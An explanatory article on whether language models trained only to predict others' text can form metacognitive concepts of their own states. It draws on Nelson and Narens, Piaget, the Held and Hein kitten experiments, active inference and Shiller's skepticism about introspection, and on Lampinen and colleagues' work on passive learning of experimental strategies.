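# Metacognition in systems that never learn from the results of their own actions

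## What are metacognition, self-referential abstraction and action feedback?

Metacognition is cognition about cognition. A system that has it monitors its own cognitive states or processes and uses the result to report on them or control them. For example, a reader may notice that they haven't understood a paragraph and go back over it. It is harder to tell whether a language model has metacognition, because language models learn from text by people, who often write about their own minds. Suppose a model answers a question about a minor medieval battle and adds "I am not sure about this". Perhaps a state inside the model that varies with how well it knows the answer produced that sentence. Or perhaps people who write about minor medieval battles tend to hedge, and the model continued the text as they would have.

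These explanations come apart when the question stays the same and the knowledge changes. Take two copies of the model and train one of them on a good history of the battle. If a monitored state produced the hedge, the better-informed copy should drop it. If the hedge came with the genre, both copies should keep it. (Even this test is not quite clean, since the history book may teach a more assured tone along with the facts.)

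The puzzle is most acute for a system that learns without ever receiving the results of its own actions. A language model is such a system in the first phase of its training, because it learns to predict text that others wrote and its outputs don't change that text. Can it form general concepts of its own states and use them, or can it only produce text that describes thinking? To answer this, we need to distinguish whether the system monitors itself, whether it can report what it monitors, and what kind of training produced each ability. Monitoring and reporting are separate because animals can monitor their own states without describing them, and a system that learns from human writing can describe self-monitoring even if it does none.

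### Monitoring and control

Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, credits the word to the child psychologist John Flavell, who coined it in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage". He defined it as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena", such as attention, memory and problem-solving. Flavell and his co-author Henry Wellman thought this knowledge consisted of generalizations about people, including oneself. On this view, children have little or no metacognition until about age five, when they begin to attribute mental states to themselves.

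*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gives a more mechanical account. It splits cognition into an object level, which performs tasks such as recalling a date, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level that updates this model. Control is the meta level starting, continuing or stopping what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level.

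They also describe some arrangements that fall short of metacognition. In one, a mechanism issues commands and gets nothing back. In another, a mechanism works like a spy, with information about the system but no power over it; their example is a time traveller who may not affect history. And when two department chairmen discuss their departments, neither stands above the other, so neither is the meta level. The spy case is relevant to language models because a network may contain a signal that tracks whether its answer is right, and researchers may be able to read that signal with their own instruments, while nothing the model goes on to write or do depends on it. Such a signal would interest researchers, but it would not be metacognition.

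A student revising for an exam goes through the whole cycle. The student sets a level of mastery to aim for, judges how well they have learned each item, and keeps studying until the judgement reaches the target. That judgement can be badly wrong. In one of Nelson's experiments, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall every one later, but they recalled 49 percent. Their judgements were poor but still counted as monitoring, because people used them to decide when to stop studying.

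This affects how to treat what people, or models, report about themselves. Nelson and Narens distinguish two uses of a telescope. An early astronomer trusts the view, while a student of optics points the telescope at something familiar to find out where it distorts. They take the second approach to introspective reports, treating them as data to be explained rather than as a direct view of the mind. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, takes the same view and treats introspection as the part of metacognitive monitoring that a subject can express. The expression need not be verbal, since experimenters can give a macaque a way to signal whether it had the impression of seeing something. Fluent speech doesn't guarantee introspective access either. Sackur recalls the 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people typically have no such access to the processes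 behind their judgements and supply plausible explanations afterwards. Here, a self-report means any statement a system makes about its own states, whatever produced it.

### First-order states, second-order states and general concepts

A first-order state is about the task or the world, while a second-order state is about a first-order state of the same system. When someone answers a quiz question, for example, first-order processes generate the answer and a second-order judgement generates the feeling of confidence in it (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*).

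They also recount two cases from earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, in which researchers compared the computation inside the network with the model's own account of it. When the model multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.64 and rounded down, the steps in its account matched those in the network. When it added 36 and 59, the network reached the correct sum through several mechanisms, including one for sums near 92, but the intermediate steps in the account were unrelated to them. In the addition case, the network carried out a first-order process, but either no second-order process tracked it or none that did affected the model's account.

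A metarepresentation is a representation whose content is another representation, such as "I am unsure of this answer". "She thinks the shop is open" is also a metarepresentation, but it is about somebody else's mind and so is not a second-order state in the sense above. There may also be second-order states that are not metarepresentations. One example might be a signal that rises when a system's candidate answers compete closely and that triggers a second attempt. The signal concerns the system's own first-order state, but it need not amount to the thought "I am unsure". Whether such a signal is enough for metacognition is disputed. Proust describes a monist camp, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, that counts uncertainty as metacognitive only if the subject explicitly judges itself to be uncertain. Dualists, including Proust, also count feelings, such as the feeling of knowing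 a name one cannot currently recall.

Self-referential abstraction asks for generality on top of this. It is a general concept of the system's own states or operations that the system can use across different tasks. Imagine a model that hedges on long multiplications because long numbers set off hedging, and hedges on medieval battles because early dates do. That model has two habits. If a single internal state, roughly "I do not know this", lies behind both, then the same state should turn up on kinds of question that the model has never met, and the model should be able to use it for something besides hedging, such as deciding when to look a fact up. (The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget thought that concepts of this general sort come from reflecting on one's own actions.)

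Nelson and Narens distinguish several judgements that people make about their own memories: how easy an item will be to learn, whether they will still recall something they can recall now, and whether they know an answer that they cannot presently retrieve. These judgements do not correlate highly with one another, and Nelson and Narens suspect that they monitor somewhat different aspects of memory. If a language model monitored itself well on one task and poorly on the next, that would not by itself set it apart from people.

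### How the training of a language model works

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training begins with an enormous body of existing text, in the way that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out. At each position the model receives the true text so far and outputs its probabilities. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next. Over a whole text x₁, x₂, …, the loss is

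L = Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make this sum smaller. In Jurafsky and Martin's running example the text is "So long and thanks for all". Having got as far as "for", their imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. With natural logarithms the loss comes to about 0.82. If the true next word were "that", the loss would be about 2.5.

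Suppose the model's top guess had been "the". At the next position its input would still read "So long and thanks for all", because the procedure ignores the guess and supplies the true word. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it means that the model's guess never changes its next input in this kind of training. Passive training is learning from data that the system's own outputs did not influence, and a base model is one that has had only this next-token training. The phase can be divided further. For example, the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of openly released models, divides it into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts.

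A model that has learned only to predict the next word is limited, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) remark in *Post-training*, so developers train this base model further to make it an assistant. Most start with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to pairs of prompts and responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), so that the model imitates good answers. This training is passive when somebody else wrote the answers, but not strictly passive when developers collect them from the model itself and keep the best.

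Preference training comes next in many pipelines. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this directly from the pairs, without a separate model to score answers. Often the pairs carry no information about how people liked the model's own behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports where most of OLMo 3's pairs came from. For 125,000 pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and a far smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from a pool of 23 open models. From these pairs, OLMo 3 learned from the successes and failures of other systems. When developers draw the pairs from the model in training, the preferences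 do carry information about its own outputs, so whether preference training gives a model feedback on what it did depends on where the pairs came from.

Reinforcement learning does settle it. The model receives a prompt x, writes its own output y, and gets a reward r(x, y). The objective is the expected reward over the model's own outputs:

J = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from p(y | x)

The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from a fixed rule that checks the output, for example by comparing a final sum with the known result. (In practice developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.)

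Next-token training and reinforcement learning change a model's weights in nearly the same way. The gradient ∇ log p is the direction in which a small change of the weights most raises the log-probability of a given piece of text. Next-token training moves the weights along ∇ log p(x), averaged over texts x from the corpus. The simplest form of reinforcement learning moves them along r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x), averaged over outputs y that the model itself produced. The methods differ in where the text comes from, and in reinforcement learning the size and sign of the update also depend on the reward r(x, y). The model learns nothing directly from outputs it never produces, because they earn no reward, so its present behaviour determines what it can learn from next.

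The order of these stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning for OLMo 2, but places reinforcement learning before DPO for Apertus 1.5. OLMo 3's "RL-Zero" line applies reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning.

### Prediction error, action feedback and reading back

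People who ask whether language models get feedback may mean any of three feedback loops, and confusing these loops leads to faulty arguments about self-knowledge.

Every language model has a feedback loop during training, in the form of an error signal on its predictions, so even passive training depends partly on the model's own performance. In the example above, the push on the model's internal score for each word equals the true value (1 for the word that occurs, 0 for any other) minus the probability that the model gave it. The score for "all" gets a push of 0.56 upward, and the score for "the" a push of 0.33 downward. A model with different probabilities would get different pushes. But the next word was fixed before the model made its guess, so the guess could not affect it. The signal is therefore instruction, which supplies the correct response and does not evaluate the consequences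 of the response that the model gave.

Action feedback is information about the results of a system's own outputs that reaches the system and changes it during learning. A child gets it when she throws a ball and sees it fall short, and a model gets it in reinforcement learning when its program fails the tests. The reward usually changes only the model's weights and never appears as text in its input, so the model can learn from its score without reading it. Proust's account of metacognitive feelings gives one reason to care about action feedback. It holds that these feelings are reliable because the subject has previously associated them with success or failure at a task. A base model has no history of success and failure in acting, but it does have a vast history of better and worse predictions, and much of the disagreement is over whether that can substitute for feedback from acting.

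The remaining loop runs when the model is in use. To generate text, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and predicts again, so it continues its own words along with the user's. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, point out that nothing marks these outputs off from the rest of the input, and compare the model to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. A model can easily comment on itself by reading back what it wrote. It can call a rambling answer doubtful, just as a stranger reading the same page could. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, no weights change in the process; only the context and the network's momentary activity do.

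Reading back and action feedback are harder to separate when a model uses tools. A model that runs code and then reads the error message has received a result of its own action, and it may do better on the next attempt. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of improvement in-context learning, and Kulveit and colleagues count it as a minimal way of closing the loop between action and perception. But the model loses what it learned when the context is gone, unless developers later train it on the episode, so to explain how a model acquired a lasting concept of its own states, we have to look at what changed its weights.

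The boundary of passive training is also unclear. Kulveit and colleagues note that a model's outputs can enter later training data when people post them on web pages, carry out plans the model wrote, or write about ideas they picked up from it. A new base model may therefore learn from a good deal of text by and about its predecessors, although its own outputs have had no influence on that text. Whether a predecessor's outputs count as the new model's "own" depends on how similar successive models are. Kulveit and colleagues think they would have to be similar enough for a later model to identify with an earlier one.

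The models that companies deploy in 2026 have been trained with reinforcement learning. If one of them hedges when it doesn't know an answer and speaks plainly when it does, it may have learned this from rewards for correct or candid answers, in which case its performance is weak evidence of what a passive learner can do. The strict question therefore concerns base models, and deployed models only for abilities that they learned through prediction and kept through later training. Outsiders cannot check where an ability came from in most commercial systems, but the developers of OLMo and Apertus have released checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so researchers can test the same model before and after each kind of feedback.

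## Why might concepts of oneself require feedback from one's own actions?

A base model learns without any feedback about the effects of its outputs. Some people suspect that this would stop it from forming concepts of itself. Their arguments draw on how children come to understand numbers, how animals learn to control their movements, and what next-token training rewards. The arguments are independent, and some have much stronger conclusions than others.

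### Abstraction from one's own actions

In *Genetic Epistemology*, Piaget (1968) tried to explain scientific knowledge by tracing how people acquire it. He studied children because nobody can observe how thinking developed in Neanderthals. He was especially interested in logical and mathematical knowledge, because it is abstract and it isn't obvious what we abstract it from.

Some knowledge comes from objects. A child who picks up various objects learns that big ones usually weigh more than small ones. The objects have those weights whatever the child does. Piaget called this kind of learning simple or empirical abstraction.

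Piaget's contrasting example came from a friend who became a mathematician. As a small boy, the friend laid some pebbles in a row, counted them from left to right and got ten. Then he counted from right to left and was astonished to get ten again. He put them in a circle and got ten in both directions. He had discovered that a sum doesn't depend on the order of counting. The pebbles did contribute something, because he could not have arranged drops of water in this way. But they had no order until he lined them up, and no sum until he put them together. Piaget concluded that the boy had drawn his knowledge from what he did with the pebbles, a process called reflecting abstraction ("reflective" in most English translations).

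Single actions such as throwing or rubbing mostly teach us about the thing we throw or rub. Reflecting abstraction draws on the coordination of actions, such as doing one before another, joining them together, or matching each with a counterpart. The boy did all of this when he arranged the pebbles and paired each with a number word. (Piaget thought the line was gradual, since even a push has some internal organisation.)

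Extended to self-knowledge, the argument goes like this:

1. Some general concepts concern how operations fit together, and not what objects are like.
2. A learner can form such concepts only by abstracting from the coordination of its own actions.
3. Concepts of one's own mental states and operations are concepts of this kind.
4. So a learner with no actions of its own cannot form concepts of its own mental states and operations.

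Piaget's lecture supports the first two premises, but it is about number and logic, and a boy who learns that order doesn't affect a sum need not have learned anything about himself. The third premise has an older source in John Locke. In *Abstraction, Re-Presentation, and Reflection*, von Glasersfeld (1991) compares Piaget with Locke, who thought that the mind gets some of its ideas "by reflecting on its own operations within itself". If we get the concepts of doubting and remembering by reflecting on our doubting and remembering, it is reasonable to extend Piaget's account to concepts of oneself.

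The second premise is the weak one. Piaget was arguing against logical positivists, who thought that logic and mathematics were only linguistic structures. He replied that if small children sort, order and match things before they can talk, their logic can't come from language. That is a good reply about children, but it leaves open whether a learner that starts with language could get its logic from language. Piaget also rejected the idea that knowledge is a passive copy of reality, because we would already have to know the original to check the copy. This objection is weaker for a base model's knowledge of text, because training supplies the true next word every time. It may still apply to the model's knowledge of the world that the text describes.

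In reflecting abstraction, as von Glasersfeld describes it, a learner carries a pattern of activity from one level to a higher one and reorganises it there. The learner need not be conscious of this. Infants do it when they solve a new problem with a coordination they already have, and Piaget said we don't know whether they are aware of any of it. When the learner does become conscious of the result, Piaget called it reflected abstraction. He thought this usually comes much later than the know-how. Aristotle, for instance, used the logic of relations in his own reasoning but left it out of the logic he constructed.

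A language model seems to learn in the opposite order. It starts with descriptions of counting, doubting and remembering, written by people who had already reflected on doing these things. Piaget's theory includes an intermediate case, which he called pseudo-empirical abstraction. A child using an abacus reads the total off the beads as if it were a property of the beads, like their colour, although the child produced it by arranging them. A model that reads worked sums also encounters properties produced by someone's operations, but not by its own. It would have to reconstruct those operations from the written sums, and the pebble example doesn't show whether a learner could do that.

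Purely internal operations may count as actions. Piaget defined an operation as an action that the subject can reverse and can carry out in thought, so an adult who counts imaginary pebbles is acting in his sense. Von Glasersfeld also treats perceiving and remembering as activities. He reads Piaget's "external" as meaning external to the process now under way, so the product of one operation can be the material for the next. He adds in a note that the motion needed in perception can often be a shift of attention rather than a physical movement. Proust likewise treats some purely mental acts as actions. If we accept these views, the inability to act physically does not by itself rule out self-concepts in a network whose later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

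One remaining difficulty is that Piaget's operations are "interiorised", meaning they start as things a child does with objects and only later happen in the head. I don't think this is decisive even on his own account, since he denied that there was any absolute beginning and traced coordination back through the nervous system to simpler organic processes.

In von Glasersfeld's account of how Piaget's children learn, a situation triggers an activity from which the child expects a certain result. When the result is different, surprise draws the child's attention to whatever was unusual about the situation. The boy with the pebbles got a result every time he counted, and was astonished because he had expected a different one. A base model's prediction errors don't show the results of its own acts, and it can't decide to count in the other direction to see what happens. So it may have activity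 in Piaget's sense, but it can't experiment.

### Learning which changes are one's own

When you turn your head to the left, the image of the room slides to the right across your eyes. It would also slide if you kept still and the room moved. In 1950 the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed an influential account of how animals tell these apart. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict how the senses will change, and then compares the prediction with what happens. If m is the command, ŝ(m) the predicted change and s the actual change, the comparison is

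e = s − ŝ(m)

Suppose a turn of the head is expected to shift the image by 10 degrees. If it does, the error e is zero and the movement accounts for the whole shift. If the image shifts by 13 degrees, something in the world accounts for the other 3.

The predictions have to come from somewhere, and they have to change as the body does. An animal can learn them by sending out commands and observing what follows. A spectator observes s but never sends m, so it has no pairs of commands and results to learn from. This suggests an argument about the self:

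1. To have a concept of itself, a system must be able to tell the changes it produces from the changes that arise elsewhere.
2. It does this by comparing the predicted results of its acts with the actual results.
3. It can learn to predict those results only by acting and receiving them.
4. So a system that never receives the results of its acts cannot form a concept of itself.

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from an experiment on kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism used its movements to carry the other around, so that both saw much the same things. Each pair spent three hours a day in the carousel, for eight weeks according to a later review, *Rediscovering Richard Held*. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge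 on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of doing so.

The riders could not guide their movements by sight, but this is limited evidence about whether they had a concept of themselves. In a follow-up that Hein and colleagues published in 1970, each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The kitten then passed the cliff test when it used the eye it had walked with, but failed when it used the other. A missing concept of itself could hardly explain this, because the kitten would not gain and lose such a concept depending on which eye was open. In another experiment in the series, riders could still learn a simple visual skill once they were allowed to walk, although it took them longer.

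It isn't certain that walking made the difference. The psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1988 and gave some of the riders toy racing cars to watch. These kittens learned to discriminate depth, which Walk's team attributed to attention. *Rediscovering Richard Held* points out that the kittens were also moving their heads a lot, which may have been how they explored the scene. The riders in the original experiment could move their legs, but those movements were unrelated to where they went. Held also tested adults who wore prisms that displaced what they saw. Most of those whom an experimenter moved about failed to adapt, but some adapted partly or fully.

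The review concludes that activity and passivity come in degrees and that nobody who is awake is ever purely passive. The kitten evidence doesn't show that a learner needs feedback from its own actions to have a concept of itself. It also can't show that a learner could do without that feedback, because even the passive kittens had been moving their own bodies since birth and were far less passive than a base model.

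Evidence from artificial learners also counts against the third premise. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that a system trained only passively can learn some strategies for later intervening in its surroundings.

A more general version of the argument comes from active inference, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep the prediction errors small. It can do this by changing its model of the world, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example in his interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose I predict that I will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. I'm not holding one now, so there is a prediction error, which I could remove by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit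 thought the theory's account of perception was fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and its account of action more disputed.

*Generating meaning*, by Pezzulo, Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston (the theory's best-known proponent), uses this theory to argue against what it calls passive AI. An organism must control its interactions with the world to stay alive, so its model must capture how its actions affect what it senses. It also constantly tests its best models by intervening in the world. Generative AI learns its models passively and so lacks this grounding, which they argue is essential to developing genuine understanding. In the article's highlights, reproduced in Bownds (2024), *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction*, they add that purposive interaction gives organisms "a sense of mattering". They suggest that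 future systems might learn what they can do in the world before training passively, or instead of it.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) similarly criticizes newer systems because their developers usually bring action into learning only at later stages, and then build everything else on knowledge from language. Organisms learn in the reverse order.

Pezzulo and colleagues' conclusion is about understanding, though, and getting from there to self-knowledge requires a further step. It seems right that any good model of the effects of action has to include the actor, but this gives a system only a limited concept of itself. From the comparison above, a system can learn that it caused a change, but not that it is unsure of an answer or has forgotten a name. A creature could predict the results of all its movements perfectly and have no concept of doubt.

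The theory may also count more things as actions than the argument needs. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, active inference includes any policy-guided adjustment of how strongly a signal counts, anywhere in a system such as the brain. A shift of attention with no bodily movement would presumably qualify. Language models also adjust how strongly different parts of their input count, so a defender of the argument has to explain why those adjustments are not policy-guided. Perhaps a base model never chooses between adjustments based on their expected effects, which would be a better objection to base models than their lack of a body.

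*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) applies the theory most directly to self-awareness in language models. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine people in a cave who know the world only from shadows on the wall, and a language model in a second cave that knows it only from overhearing those people talk. As more of the talk comes from the model, it might start to notice its own voice. They count a model's outputs as actions because the outputs affect the world through the people who use them, but the model lacks a tight loop from those effects back to learning. A person who moves their hand sees the result at once, whereas a model's outputs affect its successors' training slowly, if at all. Kulveit and Hadshar predict that models will become more self-aware as the loop tightens, because a system that influences its environment needs to model where its own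 actions come from, and such systems may tend to arrive at a concept of self.

They say they are confident that the outputs count as actions and moderately confident about the missing loop, but they call the prediction about self-awareness "speculative".

Kulveit and colleagues later made their disagreement with Pezzulo's group explicit, arguing that the passivity of language models is mostly a matter of degree. Besides the slow feedback through published text, they expect that developers could close the feedback loop by fine-tuning models on conversations with users, or more tightly by letting a model learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. The results would then come back sooner, and to a model more similar to the one that produced the outputs.

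They also offer a thought experiment in which your usual senses are replaced by the feeds from dozens of security cameras, and you want to find yourself in them. Knowing the colour of your hair would help, but waving a hand and looking for the person waving would probably help a lot more.

I find this persuasive as an argument that action is useful, but it counts against action being necessary. Someone who knows enough about their own appearance can find themselves on the screen without moving, and a language model may read a lot about language models. The person at the cameras also already has a concept of themselves. Waving helps them find the right body, but it's not obvious that it would help someone who had no idea there was a self to look for.

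One of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples raises another doubt. Suppose a model produces an unusually good explanation of a mathematical formula. People learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces whatever computation produced it. The loop has now closed, because the model's past outputs have changed the model, but nothing in the process requires the model to represent itself. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that this dynamic doesn't depend on the model having intentions or being an agent. So we need some reason beyond the closed loop to expect a concept of self.

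### What predicting other people's text rewards

The philosopher Shiller, in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, makes an argument that needs no theory of the brain. It starts from the question of what introspection would be good for:

1. Training tends to produce abilities that help with the training task, and we shouldn't expect it to produce a complex ability that doesn't help.
2. The task of a base model is to predict text that others wrote.
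3. To do this, it needs good models of the authors, and its own internal states are a poor guide to them.
4. So next-token training is unlikely to produce introspection.

We can make the third premise more precise. For given weights, the network computes its internal state h from the text so far, so h holds no evidence about the next word that the text lacks:

I(xₜ; h | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model differs from a human reader in this respect. A human reader predicting what a grieving character will say next can draw on their own experience of grief, which isn't on the page, and they have the same kind of mind as the author. Shiller grants that introspection may help people predict each other for this reason. He also grants that models might become good at imitating humans by becoming like them,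 including in their capacity for introspection, but he considers this very speculative. It might help with dialogue, but it is harder to see how it would help with code or scientific papers.

A state that adds no evidence can still save a lot of computation, so the equation doesn't settle the matter. A model can also predict badly if it accounts only for the author. Suppose a history book is about to give the year of a minor battle. The author knew the year, but the model can only narrow it down to four equally likely years. If the model gives each year a probability of 0.25, its expected loss is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. If it copies the author's certainty and puts 0.97 on one year and 0.01 on each of the others, its expected loss is about 3.46. So next-token training rewards a model for responding to the limits of its own knowledge, even when the author didn't share those limits.

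In discussing later stages of training, Shiller accepts that keeping track of its uncertainty could help a model, but he denies that this takes anything as robust as introspection. A spread of probabilities over four years is a first-order state, since it is about the years. The example therefore shows that training rewards something from which a system could build a second-order state, but leaves open whether training rewards building one.

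Shiller is only slightly more optimistic about the stages of training that do supply feedback, which suggests that he doesn't see its absence as the main problem. When developers train a model on human preferences, he thinks, it mainly needs to know what users like. He finds reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers more promising, because the model learns from its own attempts and might benefit from noticing when an approach is failing. But it could notice this by rereading what it wrote. Detecting something odd in its own processing might also help the model, but Shiller sees several steps between detecting an oddity and representing it as one's own state. He also asks why the signal should be about the model at all, when it could be part of the model's picture of the text's author.

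He also argues that introspection could help only through patterns that hold across many problems, and that a model can't use such patterns if it trains on each problem separately and has no lasting memory. I think this overlooks the weights, which are a lasting memory. If some internal sign of a failing approach is useful on thousands of problems, thousands of small updates will push the weights in the same direction. His stronger point about this stage is that reinforcement learning mostly improves abilities a model already has to some extent, so it may not be able to create one that the base model lacks entirely.

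Even a useful form of introspection might be narrow. Shiller imagines developers who sometimes copy a model's internal state at one position in a text onto the next position, and train the model to count the copies. He has no doubt that it would learn to do this, but he sees no reason why it would then be good at any other introspective task, because the parts of the network that learned to extract this information would have learned nothing else. Similarly, an animal that only needs to tell day from night has no use for colour vision. Self-referential abstraction by definition has to work across different tasks, so a skill this narrow would not qualify. The kittens that could judge a drop with only one eye had a similarly narrow skill, even though they had feedback.

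Everything so far concerns whether a model would monitor itself. Shiller has a separate argument about whether it would report what it monitored. In nearly all of a model's training text, "I" refers to whoever wrote it. He asks us to imagine predicting a thread on Reddit in which one user asks what others see when they look inward, and another begins to answer, "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". Your own inner life is of little use here, beyond the fact that you and the user are both human. A model in the same position has no reason to take "I" as referring to itself, so even if it could introspect, it would have no reason to put what it found into the user's mouth. Shiller thinks that the same goes for a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, which looks to the model much like a Reddit thread with two participants. (He explains accurate self-descriptions in another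 way, by supposing that one stored fact about the assistant produces both the behaviour and the description.)

This seems right to me for a base model, but less convincing for a model that has been through reinforcement learning. During that training, the model produces the assistant's words and its reward depends on them, but it doesn't control the user's words. This makes the assistant different from every other character in the model's training, and a learner could in principle detect the difference. The argument from control, applied to text, is that a system learns which speaker it is by discovering whose words it can change. That would at least give the model a reason to connect "I" with itself, though it wouldn't follow that the model could accurately describe any of its inner states.

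### Impossible or only unlikely?

*Rediscovering Richard Held* distinguishes three things people may mean when they say that activity matters for learning: it may help without being necessary, it may be causally necessary, or it may be part of what the learning consists of. The paper makes this distinction for perception, but it is just as useful for concepts of oneself.

Piaget's view supports the strongest claim. If a concept comes from coordinating one's own operations, a system with no operations cannot form it. But the activity Piaget considers indispensable can be internal. His theory therefore doesn't imply that a base model cannot form concepts of itself, unless we add that operations must begin as outward actions or that the learner must be able to experiment with them.

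The argument from control also implies that concepts of oneself are impossible without feedback from one's own actions, if we keep the word "only" in its third premise. The experiments don't justify that word. Pezzulo and colleagues say that intervening in the world is essential to understanding, but they don't say this about self-awareness. Kulveit and Hadshar do discuss self-awareness, but predict only that it will increase as feedback gets tighter.

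Shiller claims only that introspection is unlikely. He thinks developers could probably produce it by deliberately training for it, and he has doubts even about models that get plenty of feedback. Finding a base model with a general concept of its own uncertainty would refute the view that such a concept requires action feedback, but Shiller would only have to revise his estimate of what prediction training rewards.

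## How could a system form concepts of itself without that feedback?

If a system can form concepts of itself without feedback from its own actions, it must get them some other way. A passive learner might learn how to experiment from people who experiment, or learn words for mental states from people who talk about them. It might use its own confidence in place of outside results. Once it is running, it can also read what it has just written. Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from research on other topics, such as causal puzzles and human eyesight, so the proposals depend heavily on how well that evidence applies to a system that learns from text.

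### Watching others experiment

A student can read about experiments in a textbook and then run new ones in a laboratory. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an artificial learner can do the same.

The simplest task had five variables, A to E, linked by a hidden network of causes that changed in every episode. The agent first had five turns to push a variable up or down and see how the others responded. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible. In training, the agent only learned to imitate an expert program that tried each variable in turn, worked out the network and took the best action. D never influenced E in any training network, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E, and the agent had to discover this through its own experiments.

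The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Cruder strategies could also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four such strategies. One repeated whatever had produced the highest value of the goal variable, another looked for the action that had changed the goal variable most, and two used only correlations. The agent matched the expert's choices significantly better than any of the four strategies did. It did much worse when the researchers removed the experimenting turns or let it only watch the variables fluctuate. The agent had evidently learned a procedure for finding out how a network works.

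The procedure was flexible. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen an expert test. But the agent needed varied training examples to generalise well. The main experiment used 1,277 network structures in training, and the agent generalised less well with 428 and poorly with 195.

During the tests, the agent received the results of its actions as input, but its weights stayed fixed. It therefore had no action feedback in the sense used here, yet it had learned how to use results once it could get them. This weakens the earlier objection that passive learners can't experiment. A base model can't experiment during training, but it may learn how to from people who did.

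In another task, the agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and the reward depended on only one of these features. The agent could use a magic wand to make an object unique in one feature, then pick it up to see if it earned a reward. Agents learned to do this well only if they also learned to predict sentences that explained each result. The researchers then trained agents on examples in which the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so the rewards could not show which one mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects.

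Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token. They gave it four worked games in which the rewarded feature was always one of two, and then a new game in which it was the third. Chinchilla could solve the new game only when the worked games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When texture was the feature it hadn't seen rewarded, it also did drastically worse if the player in the worked games stopped experimenting immediately after finding the answer.

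The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of its data can learn only associations. Lampinen and colleagues reply that an experiment's results are still experimental evidence when somebody else reads them. Their agents learned more than causal facts. Knowledge of causal facts alone would be easier to explain. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), for example, attributes language models' causal knowledge to regularities in scientific writing, which track real causes because the writers understood those causes.

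People don't always learn well from experiments they don't control. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, where the machine needed two objects at once, 69 percent of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched someone else's tests. Another group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and only 12 percent succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need a tight connection between the tests they choose and the outcomes they see. Mismatched results may also have misled the last group, which would explain why they did worse than people who only watched.

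Six language models, all older than today's best, attempted the same task. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 harder games, while DeepSeek's chat model did so in one. Since all six had post-training, we can't infer from their scores what passive training alone would produce.

The larger gap is that all these puzzles are about something outside the learner. A base model reads plenty about people intervening on their own minds, such as by sleeping before an exam or writing a list to remember things, but those accounts are about human minds rather than its own.

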